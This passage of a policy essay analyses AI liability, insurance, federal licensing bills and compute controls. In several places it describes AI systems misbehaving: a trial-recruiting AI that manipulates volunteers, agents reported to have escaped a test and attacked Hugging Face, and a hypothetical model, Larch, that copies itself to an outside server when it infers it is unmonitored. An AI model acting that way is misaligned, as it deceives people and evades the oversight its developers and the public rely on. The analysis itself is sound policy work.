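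A claimant also has to work out whom to sue, since one company may build a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) explains that in most American states the victim can collect the whole award from any company found liable, which can then pursue the others for their shares. But contracts often limit how much that company can recover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The cap doesn't bind someone outside the contract who sues OpenAI directly, but a hospital sued by a patient may end up paying for a fault in a model it could not inspect.

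Europe has not solved these problems either. The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in July 2025. A revised product-liability law does cover software and AI, and it requires claimants to prove a defect but not carelessness. Allen doubts that it will help many of them, since the 1985 version produced few successful claims.

### Harms too large for a court

American regulators value the prevention of one death at about $10 million. If courts set damages at that rate, Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would cover about 3,300 deaths. An accident that killed a million people would result in damages of $10 trillion. The developer would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so it has no financial reason to care whether its worst accident would kill a hundred thousand people or a million. If the accident destroyed the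 legal system or killed everyone, no court would award damages.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth $50 billion to the company on average. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, so the gamble is bad for humanity even without counting future generations. Ordinary damages can't correct the company's incentive to take it, however strict the liability rule. According to Weil, most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters where compensation would be impossible.

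### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to collect damages early, in smaller cases that reveal a larger danger. He imagines a drug company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. They can sue for their injuries, but the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, which could cause far more harm in a more capable model. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk.

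In principle, the extra damages are simple to calculate. Let *q* be the probability that the developer's conduct causes an uninsurable catastrophe, *H* the harm in money, and *n* the number of smaller, compensable cases the same conduct is expected to produce. The developer then pays an extra *qH*/*n* in each case. Over *n* cases it expects to pay an extra *qH*, the full expected cost of the catastrophe, even if the catastrophe never happens.

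Suppose a release has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, as in one of Weil's illustrations. The harm, *H*, is $10 trillion, so the expected harm, *qH*, is $1 billion. If the company can expect 20 smaller cases (a number invented here), the extra charge is $50 million a case. Weil's illustration also includes a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, which adds $80 billion to the expected harm and raises the extra charge to about $4 billion a case. The less likely disaster accounts for nearly all of the charge, and its probability is harder to estimate.

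The July break-in at Hugging Face would be a natural case for Weil's method. OpenAI's agents took no customer data, so ordinary damages might be modest. But agents that escape a sealed test and attack a stranger's computers could plausibly do much worse, and under Weil's method OpenAI would also pay for that risk. Allen reports that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and has asked it for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by September.

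### How the proposal would fare in court

American judges would have trouble making such awards today. They allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far an award can exceed the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If each claimant in the example had suffered $5 million in harm, the $50 million charge would be ten times the compensation and the $4 billion charge about 800 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. Weil's awards could conflict with this rule because they concern a risk to almost everybody outside the case.

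A more helpful precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court let stand a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. A legislature could also allow punitive damages without proof of recklessness, though it could not remove the constitutional limits on their size.

The jury would then have to estimate *q*. Each side would bring experts, whose estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. Weil is not very worried by this, because a company decides what to do before it knows which jury it will face, so awards can vary a lot from case to case as long as they are right on average. I doubt they would be. Suppose half of all juries put the risk ten times too high and the other half put it ten times too low. The average award would be about five times too large, because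 an overestimate adds more money than an underestimate removes. The jury also knows that something went wrong, so it may treat an accident as more foreseeable than it was.

A fixed formula for damages would leave juries less discretion. The economist Robin Hanson suggested raising damages according to how many items on a list of danger signs a case displayed. Weil finds that formula arbitrary because it weights every item equally and many of the items are matters of degree. On AXRP, however, he was open to writing a good formula into statute and leaving the jury to estimate a few simple quantities, though nobody has yet produced such a formula.

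Weil also has a decent reply to those who prefer regulation because the risks are uncertain. A regulator writing safety rules must know both how large the risk is and what to do about it, while a jury needs to know only how large it is.

A more serious limit is the number of near misses. The example assumes 20 cases for a one-in-10,000 risk, or 200,000 near misses for every catastrophe, which is very generous. The table shows what each case must bear for a disaster that kills a million people:

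| Near misses per catastrophe | Extra damages per case |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | $50 million |
| 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 10 | $1 trillion |

Weil said in 2024 that insurance policies usually covered at most about $10 billion, so the scheme would stop working near the middle row. The dangers that worry many researchers most may belong in the bottom row. A model capable enough to behave well until it could escape human control would produce few or no near misses. Weil accepts this, and says that if such warnings prove rare, governments may need to consider requiring approval before models are released.

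Developers could also reduce the number of lawsuits without reducing the danger. They might train a model to avoid small, embarrassing failures, or settle early and secretly so that no jury estimated the larger risk. Weil would therefore set the highest damages where preventing the small harm would also have helped prevent the large one. This should discourage developers from fixing only the small failures, but secret settlements need a separate rule, such as a duty to report them to a regulator.

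### How insurance can make companies safer

The law can require a company to carry insurance for accidents it couldn't pay for itself. Harvard (2026), an announcement of a talk by Weil, describes a framework in which the amount of insurance a developer needs would rise with its models' dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release the model only if an insurer agreed to cover that amount. This requirement is particularly useful when a company's leaders think catastrophe is impossible, since they must persuade a more cautious insurer that would lose money if they were wrong.

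Insurance can make people careless because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the ways insurers fight it. They make the customer pay the first part of any loss, base the price on the customer's own record, monitor the customer's behaviour, and refuse cover to anyone who ignores their safety conditions. Insurance makes the world safer only if these measures prevent more harm than the carelessness causes.

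Higher premiums alone probably won't persuade frontier AI developers to take more precautions. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that uses up a $300 million policy. The expected payout is $3 million, so a precaution that halved the chance of an accident might save the developer about $1.5 million a year in premiums. By comparison, releasing a model a month early could be worth $440 million by the earlier estimate. Threatening to refuse cover is much more effective, provided the developer can't legally operate without it.

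Insurers have a mixed record as regulators. American car insurers set up a safety institute in 1959 whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Cyber insurers did much worse. Allen cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped to finance the criminals.

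*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, argues that a broad requirement for AI companies to carry ordinary insurance would repeat such failures. It proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, for the catastrophic risks that normal policies exclude. It also recommends forbidding developers from meeting the requirement through subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered such subsidiaries, which leave the company bearing its own risk, with no outside inspector. Trout works for an AI insurer, though it did not fund the research. A single insurer could inspect thoroughly, since no competitor could attract its customers with laxer terms. But like an inspection body run by the industry, it could shut out new developers, so they would need a quick way to appeal to a court.

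### Lessons from nuclear power

In the 1950s, American insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations at any price the operators could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry owes after an accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 figures, each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. The insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion, enough to pay $10 million for each of 1,600 deaths. Congress would decide how to handle any damage beyond that.

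Weil dislikes the cap on nuclear operators' liability. It helps victims of moderate accidents get paid quickly, but it leaves operators with no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. That matters less for reactors, because inspectors know how to make them safe. Nobody can yet write comparable safety rules for frontier AI, so the financial incentive is needed more there, and a similar cap would remove it.

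The shared second layer is a better idea to copy. It gives every operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety, which probably helps explain why the industry has tolerated mutual inspection for so long. If five AI developers had to share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, each would want to know what the others were doing.

Allen recommends that the federal government cover catastrophic AI losses above a set level, as it has done for terrorism since 2002. He points out that nuclear law is an imperfect guide, since a reactor accident happens in one place, while a fault in one model could harm thousands of businesses at once. A free guarantee would also subsidize risk-taking. The government could charge developers for it and vary the price with their safety, but a published pricing rule would be essential because an official would be setting prices for companies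 that may have supported or opposed the president.

### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

For now, most insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. A standard clause excluding generative AI from general business liability policies became available in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover just because a claimant alleged that AI was used.

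A few specialists sell AI insurance, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million in coverage by October 2025. In its October 2026 share-offering documents, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Insurance had already failed to cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

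Insurers understandably want to exclude AI from their policies, because they can't see how a customer uses it, they have few past claims to learn from, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey nevertheless argued in May 2026 that fears about insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow, as it did for cyberattacks. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature. To speed up the process for AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments decide promptly on insurers' requests for exclusions and require frontier companies that sell to the state to hold explicit AI cover.

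The shortage of cover makes compulsory insurance much more coercive than it sounds. If a law required $10 billion of cover and no insurer would sell more than $300 million, it would in effect ban frontier AI. A legislature that wants a ban should vote for one openly. It should also set the required amount by a public formula, because an official free to choose the amount could set it too high for a disfavoured company to meet.

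### Legal protection in exchange for safety measures

Companies often ask to be protected from lawsuits if they pass an audit or follow an approved standard. The protection can be complete immunity, a cap on damages, or a presumption of reasonable care that the claimant may try to disprove. Any of these could persuade a company to accept inspections that the government has no power to impose, and a small developer might value the certainty.

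Protecting companies from liability when they pass an audit can leave the public less safe than offering no protection, if the audit is shallow. If a precaution costs $20 million and reduces a company's expected damages by $50 million, the company will pay for it. But if a $1 million audit that doesn't check for this precaution gives the company full immunity, the company will buy the audit and skip the precaution.

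Allen suggests a federal scheme modeled on the SAFETY Act of 2002, under which the Department of Homeland Security approves anti-terrorism products. The seller's liability for an approved product is capped at the amount of insurance the department requires, and the seller can't be made to pay punitive damages. A close copy for AI would therefore rule out the punitive damages Weil relies on. It would also let one department decide which companies were protected.

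Narrower legal protection is safer. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors and researchers who test models in good faith, provided they follow established practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. For developers, a legislature could tell courts to presume that an audited company took reasonable care, but only for the risks the auditor examined. The presumption would lapse if the company hid anything or substantially changed the model, and a company's failure to follow an official standard could still count against it. Weil adds that any new safety law should state expressly that it does not displace ordinary lawsuits, because judges sometimes assume that it does.

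OpenAI's proposed federal framework supports liability for severe harms and rejects a blanket exemption. Khan finds that the framework states this as a single principle and never defines "severe risk", so Congress would have to decide almost all the important questions.

### Power in the courts

Liability does not give any single official control over AI. A claimant brings the case, a jury decides the facts, a judge applies the law, and a higher court can reverse the result. A president who wanted to use liability to ruin a critic's company would have to find someone it had harmed and then convince a court, and the company could keep releasing models while the case was pending.

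Courts are slow for the same reasons, and their results are uneven. One jury may award millions for an injury that another thinks trivial, and a poor claimant may never find a lawyer willing to sue a developer. Some harms have no obvious claimant. Weil mentions AI-driven election interference and a company whose published model leads its rivals to rush out something dangerous.

An industry with enough support in a legislature can also have its liability removed. In 2005 Congress gave American gun makers and dealers broad protection from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Governments generally cannot be sued without their consent, so the threat of damages would do little to restrain a military or intelligence agency that built a dangerous model.

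## Licences and the power to block a model

Lawsuits rarely keep a dangerous model from reaching the public. Several bills before the US Congress would let the government do so. They differ mainly in who must prove what, and in what happens to the model while officials decide.

OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS recalls, but American politics then turned against regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which helped revive the idea. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill from that month that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By mid-September, Senate negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and AI companies to have a legal duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Americans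 for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies then asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards.

### Four ways to stop a model

If training requires a licence, a developer must satisfy an official before starting a large training run. The developer has the burden of proof, and the chips sit idle if the official is slow. A training licence can prevent dangers that arise before release, such as a model escaping from a test. But the model does not exist yet, so the official has to judge the company's plans, security and record.

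Approval before release comes later, when there is a finished model to test. The developer still has to make the case for approval, and the model stays off the market if officials do nothing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls the sale of new medicines in America this way. If the rule covers only release, the developer can keep using the model internally while it waits.

A veto with a deadline prevents slow officials from holding up a release indefinitely. The developer submits its test results and may release the model after, say, 30 days unless the government objects. Officials need a good reason to object, and if they are too busy to review the results, the developer may still release the model. The FDA uses this method for human trials, which take place before drug approval. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency orders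 a hold.

A court order puts the whole burden on the government, which must persuade a judge that the model is dangerous. If the agency or the judge is slow, the company can release the model or keep selling it.

The difference between requiring approval and giving a regulator a deadline to object mattered greatly in the case of thalidomide. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed the company to start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept ruling the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She was still doing so more than a year later, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress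 replaced the 60-day rule with a requirement of approval. Kelsey was right, but she had also extended a deadline for over a year on her own judgement, which is what companies fear a hostile regulator would do.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with frontier AI. Suppose tests show that 60 of 100 new models are safe and five are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 35. An approval rule, which requires proof of safety, holds back 40 models, while a rule that requires proof of danger stops only five. Suppose also that three of the 35 unclear models are dangerous, and that officials need a month to find out which. At the earlier estimate of $440 million per model for a month's delay, holding back the 32 safe ones costs their developers about $14 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, the delay is worth it if each of the three dangerous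 models would otherwise have killed more than about 470 people. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect small accidents and people who expect catastrophes disagree about the same rule.

### The proposals of 2026

The three leading federal bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act dates from July, and its sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors first outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026).

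Anthropic has made two proposals. In June it published a framework alongside an essay by its chief executive, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It then circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) criticises the bill in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| | Who tests | Who sets the standard | Who may block, and on what showing | The company's protection |
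|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Independent verification organisations | Nobody; there are no binding federal safety standards | In the July text, the Commerce Secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | In the July text, a fast hearing at which the government has the burden of proof |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organisations | The new Commerce regulator sets up the evaluations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Court review under general administrative law |
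| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside the company | The government | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | The sponsors promise "due process" |
| **Anthropic's June framework** | A public agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | The government, at least through its supervision of the testers | The government, if outside testing points to unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |
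| **Anthropic's October draft** | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Nobody; the Commerce Department may never set one | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves a foreseeable, imminent risk | The court owes the government no deference |

By early December Congress had passed none of these. If it passed the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, AI would advance about 27-fold in that time. The Act would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

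The proposals also cover different companies. Lori Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that the July version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put heavier duties on the companies that had spent the most on AI development over the previous three years. Roughly five companies fell into this top tier. Anthropic's June framework starts at 10^25 operations but exempts developers below certain levels of revenue or research spending.

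The July FRONTIER Act gave the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use without first going to court, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew an order only by finding again that the danger was imminent. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. The government would have to prove its case, as it would in court, but the model would be suspended while it did so. By the earlier estimate, a mistaken 45-day order could cost a developer about $660 million.

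That version also had an unusual protection against abuse. The Secretary's order was the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to punish a company on that ground would have needed written findings and a hearing. But the text did not require the Secretary to act on a warning, so a Secretary who was friendly with a developer could ignore one.

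Politicians' views of state law have changed faster than the bills' basic design. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients, which otherwise found it unusually promising. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but Republican Jay Obernolte no longer co-leads it, at least for now. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, with one Republican backer.

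### How Anthropic's position changed

In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft. He wanted compulsory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

The October draft makes the power to block a model much harder for a government to use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research is no longer a ground for blocking a model,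 although Hashim notes that the draft addresses it in other provisions and has good rules on company security.

The Commerce Department would also have to build its own case instead of relying on an evaluator's findings. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider how the public might suffer without the order. He also thought the draft would make such orders harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

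Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented the proposals it had been advocating since June. The text seems to contradict this, because the June essay calls for evaluators whom the government authorises and inspects, while the October draft lets evaluators certify themselves. Bullock expects self-certified evaluators to compete on price and leniency. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

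Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved, because the Commerce Department had given it no hearing before imposing the June export controls. Mowshowitz thinks the company became more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it in particular than of a government too weak to enforce them against everyone. The draft could have protected companies from arbitrary officials without making the judge weigh the harm on only one side.

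### One model under two laws

Suppose a company has finished a model called Larch and plans to release it on 1 March. In 200 practice tasks, Larch copies itself to an outside server three times, apparently after inferring that it was unmonitored. The company thinks this is a quirk of artificial tests, and one tester fears that Larch will do the same in ordinary use, but neither can prove it. At the same rate, Larch would make about 15,000 attempts a day across a million similar tasks.

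Under the MONITOR Act, Larch stays off the market until the regulator approves it. The verification organisation reports the three cases, and the regulator asks the company to explain them, but the company can't do so by 1 March. In June its engineers trace the behaviour to a fault in training and fix it, and the regulator approves the release. The three-month delay has cost the company about $1.3 billion, and the public has gained little from it if the behaviour really was a quirk of the tests.

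Under Anthropic's October draft, the company can pay its own evaluator, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The evaluator must alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, but only if it finds an imminent risk of a kind the draft lists. The evaluator decides that three odd results in 200 don't amount to an imminent danger to more than 50 people, so Larch goes on sale on 1 March with the fault still in it.

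A bolder evaluator might send the alert anyway, but the Commerce Department would then have to go to court. Its evidence would be three log files, and the company's lawyers could show the judge hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. Unless the judge granted a temporary order, the company could release Larch before the case ended.

The comparison looks different if Larch is harmless and the company's founder has given money to the president's opponents. A hostile regulator with MONITOR's approval power could keep asking for more tests, and each request might look reasonable. Under the October draft, the same regulator would have to persuade a judge and would probably fail.

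### What American courts would allow

American courts are more suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance, known as "prior restraints", than of penalties afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that national security was at stake. An AI company could argue that a model's answers, or the code and weights behind them, are speech, and that nobody should need a licence to publish them.

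US courts have not settled whether requiring a licence for an AI model would unlawfully restrict speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption code was speech and that requiring an export licence for it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban concerned what the program did, not what it expressed. Model weights fit the second case better, since people don't read them for their ideas. In 2025, a Florida judge hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

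If courts treated a release licence as a licence to speak, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) suggests how Congress would have to design it. Maryland made cinemas submit their films to a board of censors. The Supreme Court decided that such a censor must go to court and prove its case, that it may delay a film only for a brief fixed period, and that the judge must decide promptly. A veto with a short deadline, followed by a court hearing, would come much closer to meeting those conditions than MONITOR's approval requirement. Clear criteria would also help, because in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a mayor decide, without any real standard, who could put newspaper racks on public property.

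Restrictions on research also raise a free-speech problem, because explaining a better algorithm to a colleague is speech. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. A large training run is an activity, and governments already regulate dangerous activities such as experiments on deadly viruses. A licence to train would therefore be easier to defend in an American court than the research ban that MIRI proposes.

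Agencies face further limits when they write the detailed rules. They must normally publish a draft, consider public comments and give reasons, and a court can cancel a rule if the reasons are poor. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. An agency would therefore struggle to base an AI licence on an old law.

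Congress can still leave the technical details to an agency if it provides a guiding principle. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want rules that adapt as AI changes, so their final text will have to define the agency's powers clearly without writing the tests into law. General administrative law gives companies some protection against unreasonable delay by letting a court order the agency to act, but such a case can easily outlast a model's time at the frontier.

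### Lessons from aircraft and medicines

Before an American airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must certify its design. The manufacturer has to produce the evidence, which makes sense because it knows the aircraft best. Flying has become extremely safe under this system. Supporters of licensing want the same for AI, because otherwise the public bears the risk of any dangers the developer has not yet discovered.

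Amodei used to think it was too early for binding rules. He mentions Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and the "Collingridge dilemma", which is that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers from AI would take, so he preferred disclosure laws. He changed his mind in 2026 because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure. His new position answers the objection about timing but only partly answers Hayek's, because regulators may know that a danger exists without knowing how to test for it.

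A regulator that knows too little can approve an unsafe product, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. It had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after China and the European Union had done so. An AI regulator would at first rely on developers even more than the FAA relied on Boeing, which is a good reason to use evaluators who do not work for them, as all three federal bills would.

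Requiring licences for AI models could delay their release, as it does for medicines. According to Amodei, a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process. If approving an AI model took a tenth as long, about nine months, the model could be out of date by the time it was released. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened the law in 1962. His critics replied that the number of new drugs fell in other countries too.

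Fixed deadlines would limit the delay, but under a strict 60-day limit Kelsey might have had to let thalidomide through. A sensible compromise would let the regulator extend its deadline once, with published reasons, and then require it to persuade a judge. A company would know the longest it might have to wait, and a model with an alarming test result would not be cleared just because the regulator was short of staff.

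### Whether licences protect the largest companies

Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry's control over the rules that should restrain it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could fly American routes and had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

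The cost of compliance partly supports the accusation. If approval cost $50 million per model, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of its annualised revenue of $81 billion on each approval. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 10%. Exempting small companies solves much of this problem, but a fast-growing challenger would have to pay the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. The government could reduce this burden by paying for the tests or charging companies in proportion to their revenue.

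Another remedy could be a law forbidding the AI regulator to consider competition, prices or whether the market has room for another model. Congress made a similar distinction in aviation when it abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1980s but kept the FAA, because deciding whether an aircraft is safe is a different job from deciding whether the country needs another airline.

Anthropic's October draft makes it difficult to block a model, which complicates Sacks's accusation that the company is using heavy regulation to shut out rivals. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns in the draft, and that a weak federal law could prevent a stronger one later. Companies could use either heavy or weak regulation to serve their own interests, so a company's support for regulation is poor evidence for or against capture. Legislators would do better to ask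 whose costs a particular clause raises and whose risks it reduces.

### Open-weight models and political speech

Licensing could be especially hard on developers who publish their models' weights. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards and the developer can't take it back. A cautious official would have to consider everything anyone might later do with it, and might refuse every licence application. Many of these developers also earn little from the models they give away, so they couldn't easily pay for a long assessment.

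The best argument for checking a powerful open-weight model in advance is that a court order would come too late once the weights are published, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. Congress could reduce the burden by exempting any model no more capable than weights already in public hands, since blocking it would not make anyone much safer. Foreign developers could still publish weights without American approval, which would reduce the rule's benefit but not remove it.

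Licences can also give politicians influence over speech. In September 1972, President Richard Nixon told aides that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate break-in, would have trouble renewing its television licences. Some of his associates later challenged the licences of its two Florida stations. The Post kept both after a long legal fight. Chatbots answer questions about elections and presidents, so a developer waiting for approval might quietly make its model more flattering to the government.

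Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four dangers on his list and add protections against political favouritism. Officials would then find it harder to block a model openly for its politics, but they could still use an ambiguous cybersecurity test as an excuse. Short deadlines would help more, because an official could not punish a critic by delaying a decision, and a judge would soon ask to see the evidence.

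## Limits on computing power and on the speed of development

Limits on computing power and the speed of development rely on quantities such as how many chips a company has, or how long it waited before putting a new model to use. Officials can agree on these more easily than on how dangerous a model is, a question on which honest officials may differ. Such limits therefore leave less room for favouritism than giving officials the power to block individual models. But they hold back careful developers as much as reckless ones, and some ways of enforcing them would affect many people outside the AI companies.

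### Why chips are easier to control than software

Very few factories can make the best chips, whereas anyone can copy a program at almost no cost. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-2, which came out four years earlier. Another increase of that size would need tens of millions of chips and about as much electricity as a city of a million people uses.

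A run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations is much smaller. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, as in the earlier estimate, 13,000 of them could finish the run in three months. They would use roughly as much power as 14,000 American homes, a power draw that a start-up would struggle to hide. But Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so it could do the same run on about 1% of its hardware. Governments can therefore find out fairly easily which companies are able to train a frontier model, but they would find it much harder to see what those companies do with their chips.

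### From thresholds to locked chips

The mildest control is a threshold on training compute. It only determines which companies have legal duties, and it relies on them to count their own computing operations honestly.

Officials can compare those counts with reports on data centres. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes adding regular, anonymised reports on how the owners of the largest data centres use them, and eventually inspections to check that nobody has tampered with the chips. The rule would affect few people because few own data centres that large.

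Identity checks also affect customers who rent chips. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to have written procedures for any customer renting enough compute to train a model the bill covered. The requirement would not have applied to a university renting a few dozen chips. A determined customer could split a training run between several cloud companies so that each saw only part of it. To catch this, the companies would have to pool their records, and the government would then have access to a list of everyone who rents a lot of computing power.

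Location checks are mainly a way to catch smugglers. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. Honest owners would lose little privacy, because the check shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing.

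The most intrusive tool is a lock inside the chip. For example, a chip could slow down or stop unless it received a new digital permit every month. Whoever issued the permits could shut down a hospital's computers as easily as a secret laboratory's, from another continent and without a court order. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips sold there. Nvidia replied that its chips had none, and argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. Both authoritarian rulers and criminals would want control of such a system, and none of the milder tools creates as valuable a target.

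### Testing a model against a threshold

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter.

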